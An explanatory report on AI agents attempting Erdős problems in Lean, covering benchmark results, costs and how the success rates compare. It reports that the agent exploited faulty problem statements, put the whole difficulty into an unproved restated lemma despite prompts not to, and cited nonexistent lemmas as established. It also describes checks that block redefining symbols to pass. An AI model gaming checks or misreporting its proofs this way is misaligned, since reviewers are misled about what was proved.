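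In an example run on this problem, the agent guessed early that the answer was no and divided the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the main one. The agent then split that part into smaller lemmas about nearby powers and the gaps they create, and AlphaProof proved them all.

### What the nine results settled

The nine statements belong to only seven numbered problems. Adamczewski and Bloom checked what had become of each by August 2026.

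| Problem | What the agent settled | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | The problem itself | Solved |
| 26 | A weaker variant, which it disproved, giving a stronger result | Solved |
| 741 | Both parts, under one reading of "density" | Marked solved, with another reading still open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

Some of the 353 statements are separate parts or variants of the same problem, so the 2.5% success rate is per statement, not per problem. Volunteers had chosen which problems to write in Lean, and nobody had selected them for difficulty or interest.

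The agent also exposed faulty statements of Problem 125 and the first part of Problem 741 by finding proofs that depended on an unintended meaning of "density". The team corrected the statements, and the agent then solved the corrected versions.

The team also read the best unfinished proofs for a sample of the failures. The agent often put the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved. It kept doing this even when prompted not to. In other cases it relied on nonexistent lemmas that it described as established results. Each gap was still visible in Lean as a `sorry`, but a reader might have missed it in a prose proof.

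The successful searches cost a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the failed ones. If every search had cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement resolved. The real figure may well be higher, because the failed searches ran to the limit, while the successful ones stopped as soon as they found a proof.

### Simpler agents on the same problems

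Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler agents on the nine statements. The basic agent had neither AlphaProof nor the ranked pool, so it could only edit the file and read Lean's error messages. In 100 attempts per statement, it solved each of the nine at least once. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138 but cost roughly twice as much on the others in the comparison. The basic agent solved none of the statements when it used smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof alone also solved none.

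This suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro mattered more than the software around it. The team chose the full agent for the run because simple agents had done poorly on competition problems. But the comparison covers only statements that the full agent had already solved, so it cannot show whether a simpler agent would have solved any of the other 344.

The software used with a model can still determine the result. *h1* (2026), a paper about another agent that writes Lean proofs, repeated the test on six of these statements. With the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, all 16 of the agent's attempts at Problem 125 ended in Lean timeouts, which the paper counts as failures.

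### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom's test, FrontierMath Erdős, uses much harder problems. From the 652 problems open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solutions, if a person had produced them, would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The list includes the conjecture about writing 4/n as a sum of three unit fractions and Graham's question about C(2n, n) and 105. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

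Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Comparator checks each submission separately from the model's working files. The theorem and every definition it depends on must match Epoch AI's copy exactly, so a model cannot pass by altering its own copy of Lean or redefining a symbol to make the conjecture easy to prove.

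In the first results, published on 1 September, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

The two problems Astra solved were 74 and 126. For Problem 74, Erdős and two co-authors considered infinite graphs in which any n points need only two colours once a small number of lines, depending on n, is removed. They suspected that the whole graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly that number grows with n. Astra showed that three colours are always enough if the number grows slowly enough. For Problem 126, it proved that when n is large, the sums of pairs from any n whole numbers together have far more than log n different prime factors.

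Further attempts suggest that Astra's score of two out of 68 was not luck. Epoch AI ran Astra on the same problems again, with larger budgets and different settings. Counting the original run, Astra solved Problem 74 in six attempts out of six and Problem 126 in four out of four, always for less than $300. The other four models had failed on both problems.

With more money, Astra also solved Problems 1, 548 and 571. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which different selections have different sums. The powers of 2 work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

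A score can depend heavily on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software underestimated its spending and let some attempts run to more than $500. Astra disproved Problem 1 in the benchmark run for $405, but Epoch AI didn't count the disproof when it later applied the $300 limit. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. They include 172 failed attempts at 56 other conjectures.

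The Lean requirement may also make the scores too low. OpenAI's proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages of prose, but Epoch AI reports that a full Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof uses a deep result missing from Lean's library. Under these rules, a model that found such a proof but ran out of money while formalizing it would score zero.

Scores can differ greatly when the problems come from a different source. First Proof (2026) ran its third round in October with ten research questions that already had unpublished proofs of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly in prose, for $36 in total, and a more elaborate system built on it answered nine for $1,888. A score of 70% on these questions is consistent with 3% on Bloom's list because these questions were known to have short proofs and the answers did not have to be in Lean.

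### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems from all fields of mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says the event became known as the "Mathpocalypse". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given, or about 8% if special cases count.

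OpenAI reported the number of problems attempted, which most of the winter's announcements did not, but it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

The release also included solutions to many of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős. By 29 October, Epoch AI's page for the test listed 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved by someone. Epoch AI's own early attempts with Astra solved five of these, so at least 12 more had been solved in about two months.

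The 17 include solutions found by any method and at any cost, whereas a benchmark score counts only the problems one model solves within the budget, with one attempt at each. The figure of 722 is even less comparable to a score because it counts manuscripts, about two per problem, and most of the problems are not on Bloom's list. Only 42% of the October proofs came with a complete Lean proof, which the benchmark requires.

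OpenAI's solutions don't raise any model's official score, but they could make later scores misleading if new models are trained on the published proofs. This had not happened by 29 October, because the training data of every model tested ended in June or earlier. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. Scores on the two lists won't be comparable, because the shorter list will lack the problems AI has found easiest and will probably be harder.

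### What later tests say about the winter

Three tests on Erdős problems produced similar percentages.

| Test | Problems | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 listed as open | A correct answer in prose, including solutions found in print | 13 (1.9%) |
| AlphaProof Nexus, published May 2026 | 353 Lean statements | A Lean proof | 9 (2.5%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | 68 chosen by Bloom | A Lean proof for at most $300 | 2 (2.9%) |

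Because the problems became harder and the standard of proof rose, a constant success rate over the eight months would be a sign of progress, even though the figures seem to suggest that AI hardly improved. The later lists no longer included problems that the winter's tools had already solved, which were presumably among the easiest. *From Solvers to Research* argues that even Aletheia's 13 out of 700 should not be treated as a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

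Results on a fixed list of problems measure progress more clearly. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and it proved 44, or 9%. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested newer models on the same conjectures, with one run and at most $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Some of the gain may come from differences in the software, but a threefold increase at similar cost suggests that the models had improved considerably.

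GPT-5.5 resolved about a quarter of these conjectures but none of Bloom's 68. GPT-5.2 Pro, which produced most of the winter's best-known proofs, is an earlier model, so it would very probably have solved none of the 68 either. This supports Tao's view that the problems solved that winter were among the easier Erdős problems.

The later tests cannot show how many failed attempts came before the solution to Problem 728, or how often GPT-5.2 Pro would solve it again. Running a newer model on Problem 728 wouldn't help, because the proof has been public since January and may be in the model's training data. GPT-5.2 Pro came out before the solution, so researchers could still test it on the list as it stood in December 2025, if OpenAI keeps the model available. They would have to run it many times on each problem and record every failure and its cost.
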